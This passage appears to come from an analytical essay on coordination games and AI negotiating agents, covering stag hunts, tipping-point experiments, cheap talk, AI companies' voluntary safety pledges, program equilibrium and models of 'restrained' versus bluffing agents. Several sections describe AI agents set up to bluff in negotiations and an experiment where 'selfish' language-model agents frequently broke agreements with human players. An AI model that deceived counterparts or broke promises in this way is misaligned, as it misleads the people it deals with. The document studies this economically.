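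| Confidence needed | Equivalent b | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 5.25 | 84% | 97% |
| 47% | 3.1 | 59% | 40% |
| 53% | 2.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 67% | 2.5 | 44% | 10% |

Greed can't explain why players choose the hare in a stag hunt, so doubt about the other player brought cooperation down to 10% in the last game. In the third row, about four in ten students were willing to start with the stag, and half of them gave up on it.

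Risk dominance was only a rough guide. In the second row the stag was slightly safer, yet most students had abandoned it by the end. When other students played only one stag hunt per round, they cooperated much more, and cooperation rose to high levels in a game that required 62% confidence. Dal Bó and colleagues also reanalysed eight earlier experiments with 970 people. In games where the hare was safer, some sessions ended with everyone choosing the stag and others with no one choosing it. Two marketplaces with identical payoffs could therefore end up with very different standards of honesty, depending on how each started.

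In one of the eight experiments, by Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck, 192 people played for 75 rounds. All three of its games required 80% confidence, but they differed in how much a player lost by choosing wrongly. The safe choice was more common where that loss was larger. But *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* disputes that explanation, reporting that the size of the loss had no effect once the experimenters held constant the range of the stag's payoffs relative to the hare's. Changing that relative range had a sharp effect. If managers react in the same way, compensating exploited firms could have a larger effect than the formula suggests, because it also narrows the range of results an honest agent can get.

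### One weak link

Group size matters a great deal when a single person can spoil the result for everybody. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this with students at Texas A&M University, in experiments that Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes in detail. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

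0.60 + 0.20 × the lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

In groups of 14 to 16, students began with widely varying efforts, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing the lowest level, 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, and 84% immediately chose the highest level, 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds, so several rounds of nearly perfect cooperation had not given the students lasting confidence in one another.

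Crawford observes that most people seem to find high effort a good bet in a small group and a bad one in a large group. The arithmetic supports this. For a student who is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to pick one of the two, 7 is worth choosing if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose it. She therefore needs to be 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of 14 others if they decide independently.

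In Sen's strict version of the assurance problem, a person cooperates only if all the others do, so one defector is enough to end cooperation. A shared pool of supplier ratings might be this fragile if one firm's agent could fill it with fake reviews. In most bargaining, however, a bluffing agent harms mainly the firms it deals with, and everyone else is concerned with how common such agents are.

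Experimenters have built large groups that coordinate well by starting with small ones and adding a few people at a time. This method works only if the newcomers can see what the group has done before.

### Two populations

Owners in a real market will have different values of b, so they will need different amounts of confidence. Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed threshold models for situations like this. Each person has a threshold, the share of others who must act before she will. If an owner meets counterparts at random, the share of them who are restrained is also the probability that the next one will be restrained, so her threshold is the belief threshold worked out above.

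Granovetter showed that one person's willingness to join can determine whether a riot spreads. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot unprompted, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs to see two people rioting instead of one, the first person riots alone, even though the other 99 people are unchanged.

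Now imagine two populations of principals. In both, 5% always use restrained agents, 25% never do, and the other 70% are conditional cooperators. In the wary population, the conditional cooperators' thresholds are spread evenly from 20% to 90%. In the trusting population they are spread evenly from 10% to 60%. Each period, every conditional cooperator looks at the share of principals who were restrained last time, x, and compares it with her threshold. While x is within the range of thresholds, the next share, in percent, is

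wary population: 5 + 70 × (x − 20)/70 = x − 15

trusting population: 5 + 70 × (x − 10)/50 = 1.4x − 9

In the wary population, restraint falls by 15 points every period. The trusting population has a tipping point at 22.5%, the share x at which 1.4x − 9 equals x. Restraint spreads above that share and collapses below it.

| Period | Wary, starting at 75% | Trusting, starting at 20% | Trusting, starting at 25% |
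|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 19% | 26% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 30% | 16% | 29% |
| 4 | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| 5 | 5% | 9% | 36% |
| 6 | 5% | 5% | 41% |
| 8 | 5% | 5% | 59% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 75% |

The wary population always ends at 5%, even if every conditional cooperator starts out restrained. Those with thresholds above 75% leave first because of the 25% who never take part, their departure puts off the next group, and so on down. The trusting population stays at 75% once it gets there. (Contributions also decay in public goods games, but mainly because of the self-serving bias.)

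A temporary push, such as a year of subsidies for restrained agents, would permanently change the trusting population if it lifted the share above 22.5%. In the wary population, its effects would disappear within a few periods. Both populations contain 70% conditional cooperators, so a survey that only counted them could not tell the two populations apart. It would also have to ask each person how many others must be restrained before they would join in.

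Seventy per cent is also a high estimate, since conditional cooperators were always less than half of the participants in Baader and colleagues' games. If only 40% of the trusting population were conditional cooperators and 55% never took part, restraint would fall from 45% to 33%, then 23%, and eventually to 5%. With so few conditional cooperators, restraint could sustain itself only if their thresholds were even lower.

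### Tipping points in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point by planting a committed minority in a group. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants named the face in a picture, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

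In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, a majority switched, and in one case one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

When a new name is just as good as the old one, people should benefit from switching only once half the group uses it. Smaller minorities could succeed because people judged by their last dozen or so meetings, and some happened to meet several confederates in a row. Centola and colleagues calculated that the necessary minority grows as people remember more meetings, and warned that 25% is not a universal figure. Applying it to restraint would be especially risky because a bluffer does best when everyone else is honest, whereas nobody in this experiment could gain by keeping the old name after the others had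 switched.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, let change start from within the group. Their 1,020 students played in 54 groups, mostly of 20, and chose blue or green in each round. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over time green became the better choice for more and more of them, and they all knew this. But a student whose random partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people in the group who chose the partner's colour, so the first to switch to green paid the most.

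In this game the tipping point is

50% − 50% × (benefit of the preferred colour ÷ largest penalty)

so the researchers could set it by changing either amount.

| Condition | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|
| Tipping point at 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Tipping point at 30%, through a larger benefit | 6 of 6 |
| Tipping point at 23%, through a smaller penalty | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 1 of 6 |
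| 43%, with a poll of preferences | 5 of 6 |
| 43%, with public information about preferences | 4 of 6 |
| 43%, with faster feedback on what others chose | 1 of 6 |

When students could set the penalty, they raised it over time, even though almost all of them would eventually have been better off with green. They seem to have wanted to avoid the cost of a messy transition. The poll and the public information left the payoffs unchanged but helped most groups to switch. (VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the researchers, counts ten successes out of 12 for these two conditions instead of nine.) Faster feedback did little to help, and it discouraged many students from trying to switch because they quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue.

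Telling principals how many others use restrained agents could have the same discouraging effect while the number is low. Telling them how many others would like to use restrained agents is more promising. Even then, change needs people who are willing to accept a loss. Most of those who led the move to green would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, including in groups that did switch.

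A push for restraint may also fail to spread from one group to another. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, which describes an experiment held around the 2020 US election, found that persuading some people doesn't reliably lead the rest to follow when they identify with different groups. If people came to associate honest agents with one political party, its opponents might not adopt them, however many other people did.

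### Underestimating other people

Real principals have to guess the true share, which everyone in the trusting population knows, and on at least one subject people guess far too low. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes. When asked how many out of 100 people in their own country would do the same, they guessed 43 on average. The average guess was below the actual figure in every country.

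An error like that could destroy restraint that would otherwise last. Suppose 75% of the trusting population are restrained, but everyone underestimates that share by 26 points. They believe it is 49%, so some of those with higher thresholds drop out and the true share falls to 60%. People then believe it is 34%, and the true share falls to 38%, then 8%, then 5%. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the true share is now lower than the 49% people wrongly believed at the start.

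Something similar could keep restraint from ever starting. If 5% of agents are restrained, a principal may conclude that the owners of the other 95% prefer them unrestrained, while most of those owners may be concluding the same about her.

In the climate survey, people who guessed one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to say they would give. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willing people may guess high because they assume that others are like them, as the Zurich students did, in which case correcting the guesses would achieve less. The 69% may also be too high, since people could say yes without giving any money. Still, in a separate American sample, those who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said no. But if some who said yes would not keep paying every month,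 the guess of 43% might be closer to the share who would actually give.

People don't always underestimate each other. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, participants' expectations of human partners were about right. With AI agents, people seem more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because an owner who catches an agent lying will remember it but won't notice when an agent could have lied and didn't.

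### A rule that covers part of the market

A mandated floor is a legal minimum standard of conduct that binds all competitors. In practice, a law may cover only firms above a certain size, or only those in one country. Suppose the law covers the same share of each type of principal, everyone covered obeys, and everyone still deals with others at random. The table shows where each population ends up if it starts at 5%.

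| Share of principals covered | Wary population | Trusting population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% restrained | 5% restrained |
| 6% | 11% | 77% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 30% | 65% | 83% |

In the trusting population, a legal floor that covers only 6% sets off a slow chain of voluntary restraint. No such chain reaction occurs in the wary population, but when the floor covers 30%, half of the other 70% also choose restraint. If the government then repeals the law, restraint falls back to 5% in the wary population but stays at 75% in the trusting one.

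The covered firms may earn less as a result. In the bluffing example, if the law covers a fifth of firms and all the rest still bluff, a covered firm earns an average of $600 per deal and an uncovered one $1,800. Both earned $1,000 before the law. In money terms, covered firms are worse off than before until the law covers a third of the market or enough of the other firms stop bluffing too. Until then, they have good reason to move abroad, split into smaller companies or lobby for repeal.

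A legislator who can cover only a fifth of the market could instead choose firms that deal mainly with one another, such as all the traders on one marketplace. These firms would be honest with honest counterparts and earn $3,000 a deal from the start. But firms elsewhere would never deal with them and would have no more reason for restraint than before. Experiments in which groups were built up from a few people suggest a way to get both benefits. The legislator could begin with one marketplace, then extend the rule to a few more firms at a time, letting each newcomer see the record of those already covered.

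## Are promises and public pledges enough?

The easiest way for a firm to reassure others is to promise that its agent will be honest. The pump maker could email this promise to the motor maker before they bargain, or announce to the whole industry that its agents never bluff. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked by the listener. They can still matter in an assurance game if they change what the listener expects.

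*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe someone who announces what she will do. The announcement is self-committing if she would want to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A woman who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to, so that they can eat together, passes both tests, because she gains nothing by sending him to the wrong one.

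### Aumann's objection

In the assurance version of the bluffing example, where both owners have b = 3, a promise of honesty passes the first test. If the pump maker's owner thinks the motor maker believes her promise, she expects the motor maker to be honest, in which case she gets 6 by being honest and 5 by bluffing. An agreement to be honest therefore looks self-enforcing.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that such a promise fails the second test. Suppose the pump maker's owner has lost her nerve and decided to bluff. She will get 5 if the motor maker is honest and 1 if it bluffs, so she gains 4 if her promise persuades it to be honest. If she means to be honest herself, she gains 6 by persuading it. She will make the promise whether or not she means it, so the motor maker learns nothing from it.

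Aumann's objection applies only when a player who breaks the agreement does better if the other keeps it than if both break it (T > P). A hunter who can catch a hare whatever his companions do has no reason to mislead them about his plans. But T > P always holds when players agree not to exploit each other, so promises of restraint are harder to rely on.

A promise can still be informative if some people dislike lying. Suppose that 40 firms in 100 intend to be honest and 60 intend to bluff. If all 100 promise honesty, a listener still puts the chance of honesty at 40%, which is too low for an owner with b = 3, who needs 50%. But if half of the bluffers are unwilling to lie and stay silent instead, only 70 firms promise honesty, and 40 of them mean it. The chance that a firm will keep its promise is then 57%, which is enough for that owner.

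### Talking before a stag hunt

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested a game to which Aumann's objection doesn't apply. A player who chose the safe move got 800 points whatever the other player did. If both players took the risk, they got 1,000 points each, but a player who took it alone got nothing.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) repeated that game at the University of Manchester and compared it with a second one. In the second game, the safe move paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 otherwise, so a cautious player had a reason to lie. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested three games of this second kind with students in Barcelona. The table shows how often both players took the risk.

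| Experiment | Who sends a message | Cautious player gains by lying | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |

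The Manchester results fit Aumann's objection well. Players promised to take the risk about equally often in both games. But when both had promised, both kept their word 93% of the time in the first game and only 25% in the second. Given how people behaved in the second game, a player earned most by promising to take the risk and then playing safe.

The Barcelona results don't fit it. Senders promised to take the risk 95% of the time. When they promised, 94% of them kept their word and 94% of the receivers took the risk too. Charness also tried the payoffs of Clark and colleagues' second game, and both players took the risk 84% of the time, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. He suggested that messages may be harder to interpret when both players send them at once, that people may trust a handwritten note more than a message on a screen, or that students in the two cities expected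 different things of each other.

The order of events also mattered. When senders had to choose their move before writing their message, and receivers knew this, both players took the risk only 38% of the time. Nearly everyone took it in two of the six groups, while two others soon gave up on it almost completely. The economist Joseph Farrell had predicted something like this in 1988. Someone who has already decided to play safe has reason to lie, but someone who promises first and then decides may conclude that the other player now trusts her, which makes the risk worth taking. Customers have less reason to believe a firm's pledge about agents it has already set up, because they know it made its choice before it spoke.

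In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling present a model in which talk can work despite Aumann's objection because players doubt that everyone else is thinking strategically. Players have a very slight preference for telling the truth, which matters only when they would otherwise be indifferent. A naive player who doesn't understand the payoffs has no reason to lie, so he says what he will do. A slightly more sophisticated player expects to meet someone naive and therefore believes what he hears. A player who thinks one step further expects to be believed, so he promises to take the risk and then takes it.

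Reassuring a whole industry takes more than reassuring one partner. In experiments summarized by Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber, whom Ellingsen and Östling quote, one cautious player can lower everybody's earnings. Talk can bring even large groups to the best outcome, but everyone has to send a message and know what the others sent. A pledge signed by a few leading firms would fall well short of those conditions.

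### Words and past conduct

A buyer who doubts a seller's promise can also look at how the seller treated its last customer. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) compared promises with information about past conduct in an experiment with students in Pittsburgh. Each student played ten rounds of each game, with a new partner every time. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced an intended move. In others, one player saw what the partner had done in the previous round, and in the rest, players got neither kind of information.

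| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with no information | 22% | 61% |
| Cooperated with announcements | 40% | 84% |
| Cooperated with past moves visible | 40% | 76% |
| Announcements that matched the actual move | 63% | 89% |
| Past moves that matched the current move | 72% | 80% |

Announcements were a better guide than past moves in the stag hunt, but the reverse was true in the prisoner's dilemma. In this stag hunt, the safe move always paid the same, so nobody gained by lying. Duffy and Feltovich also tested chicken, where a player sometimes wants to mislead a partner, and past moves were again the better guide (67% against 54%). This suggests that a motor maker should give more weight to the pump maker's record than to its promises.

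In a later experiment, *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich let people see both a partner's words and the partner's record. This improved results when the two agreed and made them worse when they conflicted. Bracht and Feltovich found that in a trust game, letting the first player see how the second had treated someone else raised cooperation substantially, while promises had little effect. A restrained agent is well placed to build a good record, but a used-sofa seller who deals with each buyer once will have trouble checking it.

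### Promises in a prisoner's dilemma

In theory, talk should do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests.

People still cooperate more after talking. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of experiments and concluded that pure self-interest explained the effect of language less well than it explained any other result in the data. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by only 0.46. Firms' public pledges and agents' opening messages are written, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to their effect.

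People sometimes break nearly all of their written promises. In the prisoner's dilemma in Charness's experiment, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but they kept only seven of their 71 promises. Exploiting a cooperator earned a player a third more than cooperating with him (120 points instead of 90). In Duffy and Feltovich's game, it earned only a seventh more (80 instead of 70), and players kept about half of their promises. The larger temptation in Charness's game may account for some of the difference.

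Talk could raise cooperation by reassuring people who want to cooperate if the other side does, but it could also work on people who have no such preference. A rise in cooperation after talk therefore does not by itself show that people were in an assurance game all along. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a prisoner's dilemma played for moderate stakes is "really a coordination game", because many people do want to cooperate if the other side does. But suppose the pump maker's owner cares only about money, except that breaking a promise would bother her as much as losing $2,500. Once she has promised to be honest, honesty is worth 3 to her and bluffing is worth 2.5 if the motor maker is honest. If the motor maker bluffs, honesty is worth 0 and bluffing is worth −1.5. She does better by being honest in both cases, so she needs no assurance about what the motor maker will do.

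In 2006, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed a related explanation, that people keep promises to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing someone who relied on them. It is equally hard to interpret cases where talk fails to produce cooperation. Clark and colleagues' second game was a stag hunt even in money terms, yet players who talked first still reached the better outcome together less than a fifth of the time.

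The people who receive promises provide better evidence because they have made no promise themselves. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, receivers cooperated 50% of the time after a promise to cooperate and 16% of the time after an announcement that the sender would defect. A receiver who cared only about money would have defected in both cases. Receivers who cooperated after a promise gave up about 20 cents a round on average, in a game that paid at most a dollar a round. Conditional cooperation can explain that choice, but a dislike of lying can't.

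### Promises from AI players

In the experiments on the machine penalty, people cooperated with language models as often as with other people only when the models acted fairly. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines how promises contribute to this. Its 1,152 participants played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Some partners were people and others were language models, and participants always knew which. Before choosing a move, the two players exchanged two rounds of messages.

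The researchers gave the models one of three personalities. A cooperative agent tried to help the human, a selfish agent pursued only its own earnings, and a fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own. All three kinds often agreed to cooperate. The cooperative agents always kept the agreement, the fair agents occasionally broke it, and the selfish agents frequently did.

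People cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents than with human partners, even though they rated the agents more trustworthy. They also disagreed about whether most other participants would return such an agent's cooperation or take advantage of it.

The agent that always kept its word did not do best, which suggests that doubt is not the only obstacle to cooperation. Many participants apparently trusted its promise and exploited it, as the second players in Karpus and colleagues' trust game did when an AI had cooperated with them. This is awkward for a company that wants to sell restrained agents.

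This doesn't mean that an agent should sometimes break promises. The three kinds of agent differed in personality and in what they wrote, as well as in how often they lied, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of lying. People may have responded to the fair agents' insistence on a fair deal. A restrained agent could insist on one without lying, for example by promising to be honest and saying that it will walk away if the other side is not.

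### Did AI companies keep their pledges?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what the models can and can't do. Nobody had the job of checking, and there was no penalty for breaking a promise, so these pledges were close to cheap talk.

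In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

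The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
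| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which is also good advertising. They averaged 17% on protecting models from theft, which costs money and which customers can't see, and 11 scored zero.

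A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some promises also made little sense for some signers, such as those that mostly don't develop their own models.

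A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior, because Jennifer Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the pledge and no comparison with companies that never signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers think the first group's ordinary business practices were probably already closer to the commitments.

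Even so, the scores support part of Aumann's objection. All 16 companies made much the same promises, but their scores for public evidence of keeping them ranged from 13% to 83%. A customer could have learned little about what a company was doing from the fact that it had signed.

Companies have been no better at keeping later pledges. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from their most advanced models. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracked these promises, found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept them.

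By 2026 the largest developers had published fuller safety policies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reported that seven independent experts had graded nine companies for the index, which found that companies were reversing their earlier bans on military use. Anthropic ranked first, yet the institute urged it to undo part of the latest revision of its safety policy. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) also reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A company can withdraw a pledge as easily as it made it, so a rival that relies on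 one cannot be sure it will still hold next year.

None of these pledges covered bluffing by a company's agents in negotiations, and one that did could be much more specific. Jennifer Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state exactly what a company will do and what would count as proof. A pump maker might promise that its agent will never mention a rival offer without a document to back it up, and that any supplier may ask to see the document. It could also put down a deposit that it loses if a supplier catches the agent lying. The deposit would have to be as large as the fine a regulator would need to keep even a money-minded owner honest, and a promise backed by that much money would no longer be cheap talk.

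## What happens when a restrained agent can be recognised?

Instead of putting down a deposit, a pump maker whose promises nobody believes could send an agent whose rules make bluffing impossible, and let the motor maker see those rules before they bargain. The motor maker then doesn't need to know whether the pump maker's owner is honest, because the agent will be honest either way. Economists call such an agent a commitment device because it takes away options that its user might later want, so that others can rely on the user.

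### Contracts and programs that the other side can read

Economists first studied this idea with human delegates. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) analyses games in which each player hires someone to play for him under a contract that everybody can read. If a motor maker knows that the pump maker's purchasing manager will lose his bonus for bluffing, it can predict what the manager will do without guessing at the owner's motives. Fershtman and colleagues showed that with such contracts, any outcome where no player can do better without making another worse off can become the game's only credible equilibrium.

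The contracts have to be public and hard to change. Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2009) cites a 1991 proof by the economist Michael Katz that delegating under secret contracts doesn't change a game's equilibrium outcomes. A contract that the owner and the delegate can freely rewrite during the game has no effect either, because they will rewrite it whenever that benefits them. Gerratana and Koçkesen found that a contract can sometimes stay credible when one party to it can't see everything that happens, because the other then has trouble proving that a change is worthwhile. An owner who can change her AI agent's settings alone in a few seconds faces no such obstacle, so showing the rules commits her only if she can't alter them before the deal is done.

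*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) replaced the delegate with a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose each firm submits a program that is honest if the other program is identical to it, and bluffs otherwise. Each firm then gains 3. If one firm submits a different program, the other firm's program bluffs and the firm that switched gains at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Mutual honesty is therefore an equilibrium of a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even between owners who care only about money.

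This is far from the only equilibrium. Two programs that always bluff are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure even if the others did their worst, which is 1 in the bluffing example. The motor maker might always be honest while the pump maker bluffs half the time, for average gains of 1.5 and 4 respectively.

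The test for identical programs also fails if one firm's programmer adds a blank line, because the programs no longer match and both bluff. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will. These programs don't need identical code and never cooperate with a defector. But proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, so in *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed running the other program instead of analysing it.

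Two programs that each ran the other before deciding would never finish. Oesterheld's program avoids this by being honest outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise running the other program and copying its move. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations runs about 20 programs deep on average before one is honest outright, and all the others copy it. Against a firm that always bluffs, the program is honest 5% of the time, so the bluffer averages 1.2, below the 3 it could have had.

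With three or more firms, each simulation can start several others and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving every program the same list of random numbers, so that they all stop together. Simulating programs can then sustain nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, but they sustain fewer without the shared list.

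### Two kinds of people and two kinds of agent

Ao and Wu study a much simpler agent, which reads nothing and can only be honest. Their model has conditional cooperators, with the bonus b, and selfish people. Everyone knows how common each type is, but not which type a particular person is. Each deal has four steps:

1. Chance pairs two people.
2. Each chooses a restrained or an unrestrained agent, at no cost.
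3. Each sees which kind the other has chosen.
4. People with unrestrained agents decide whether to bluff. Restrained agents are honest.

Suppose the payoffs are those of the bluffing example, with b = 3, and 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without restrained agents, a conditional cooperator will be honest only if her counterpart is at least 50% likely to be honest. That likelihood is at most 40%, so everyone bluffs and gains 1.

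Once restrained agents are available, a conditional cooperator can compare what she would get with each kind of agent:

- If she meets another conditional cooperator with an unrestrained agent, her restrained agent reassures him. They are both honest, which is worth 6 to her instead of 1.
- If she meets a selfish person, he exploits her restrained agent, and she gets 0 instead of 1.
- If she meets someone with a restrained agent, her choice makes no difference, because she would be honest with that person anyway.

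Let x be the share of conditional cooperators and m the share of them who use restrained agents. Her average gain from choosing a restrained agent is then

5x(1 − m) − (1 − x)

When nobody uses a restrained agent yet (m = 0), this is positive if x is above 1/6. People therefore start using restrained agents once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. Without these agents, honesty requires conditional cooperators to make up half the population.

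Not every conditional cooperator needs one, because a single restrained agent is enough to reassure a pair. As more people adopt them, fewer conditional cooperators are left to reassure, and the gain shrinks to zero when

m = 1 − (1 − x)/(5x)

At x = 40%, this gives 70% of conditional cooperators, or 28% of everyone.

About 15% of deals are now honest on both sides, up from none. In another 34%, a selfish person exploits someone's restrained agent, and in just over half, both sides still bluff. Selfish people earn 5 per deal with the 28% of people who have restrained agents and 1 per deal with everyone else, for an average of 2.12. Conditional cooperators average 1.31 in money, with 1.2 for those who have restrained agents and 1.56 for those who kept unrestrained ones. Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain the most.

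A restrained agent also avoids Aumann's objection to promises. A selfish person loses nothing by promising to be honest, but she would earn 1.2 instead of 2.12 if she chose a restrained agent. Here she can imitate an honest person only by being honest. Ao and Wu contrast this with older theories in which selfish people learn to imitate the signs of a trustworthy character until those signs mean little.

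### Why demand for restraint wears away

Selfish people in this example earn 62% more than conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that preferences slowly become more common if they earn more money, as might happen if firms that bluff expand faster or other owners copy them. The table shows what happens as conditional cooperators become rarer.

| Conditional cooperators | Share of them with restrained agents | Share of everyone | Selfish people earn | Conditional cooperators earn |
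|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 28% | 2.12 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 53% | 16% | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The share of conditional cooperators stops falling at one sixth. By then nobody uses a restrained agent, everybody bluffs, and conditional cooperators and selfish people earn the same. The share also falls to one sixth if it starts above one half, since selfish people earn more in every equilibrium where the share is above one sixth.

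If nobody had invented restrained agents, the 40% would have stayed at 40%, because preferences that nobody acts on carry no disadvantage. The population would have kept bluffing, but more than twice as many people would have been ready to respond to a law or certificate introduced later. Hendrycks expected restraint to lose because it gives up profitable options. In Ao and Wu's model, restraint works well enough to attract users, and those users then make selfishness more profitable.

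### Agents that are hard to recognise or sometimes slip

Suppose a counterpart recognises a restrained agent only with probability ρ. As long as ρ is above one third, the share of conditional cooperators needed for adoption rises from 1/6 to 1/(6ρ). If ρ is one half, the cutoff is one third, and in the population with 40% conditional cooperators, adoption among them drops from 70% to 33%. Restraint that nobody notices reassures no one, and its user can still be exploited. But the erosion also stops sooner, at one third.

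An agent whose restraint occasionally fails has the opposite effect. Suppose the rule against bluffing fails 10% of the time, leaving the user free to do as she likes. Counterparts still trust the agent, since it is honest at least 90% of the time, and its user can sometimes defend herself against a bluffer. She will also sometimes bluff a conditional cooperator whose agent is unrestrained, because she takes him for a selfish person. As a result, the cutoff falls slightly, from 16.7% to 15.5%, and the erosion goes further.

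This holds only for small failure rates. With these payoffs, if the restraint failed more than a third of the time, selfish people could start choosing restrained agents themselves. The agent would earn them other people's trust, and they would bluff whenever the restraint failed.

### The right to walk away

So far, everyone has had to deal with whoever came along. Ao and Wu also consider letting either side refuse after seeing the other's agent. If either does, both fall back on an alternative, such as a second-choice supplier. Suppose this alternative is worth 0.6 to each, which is better than being exploited (0) but worse than mutual bluffing (1).

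There is now an equilibrium in which everyone uses a restrained agent and refuses to deal with unrestrained ones. Anyone who switches to an unrestrained agent in order to bluff gets 0.6 instead of 3, because nobody will deal with it. Selfish people therefore choose restraint too. They and the conditional cooperators both earn 3, so conditional cooperators don't become rarer. The equilibrium exists however few conditional cooperators there are.

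With refusal, selfish people in effect face an assurance game, even without b. Let y be the share of people whose restrained agents refuse unrestrained ones. A selfish person earns 3y + 0.6(1 − y) with such an agent and 0.6y + (1 − y) with an unrestrained one. The two are equal when y is one seventh, or about 14%, and she does better with restraint only above that tipping point.

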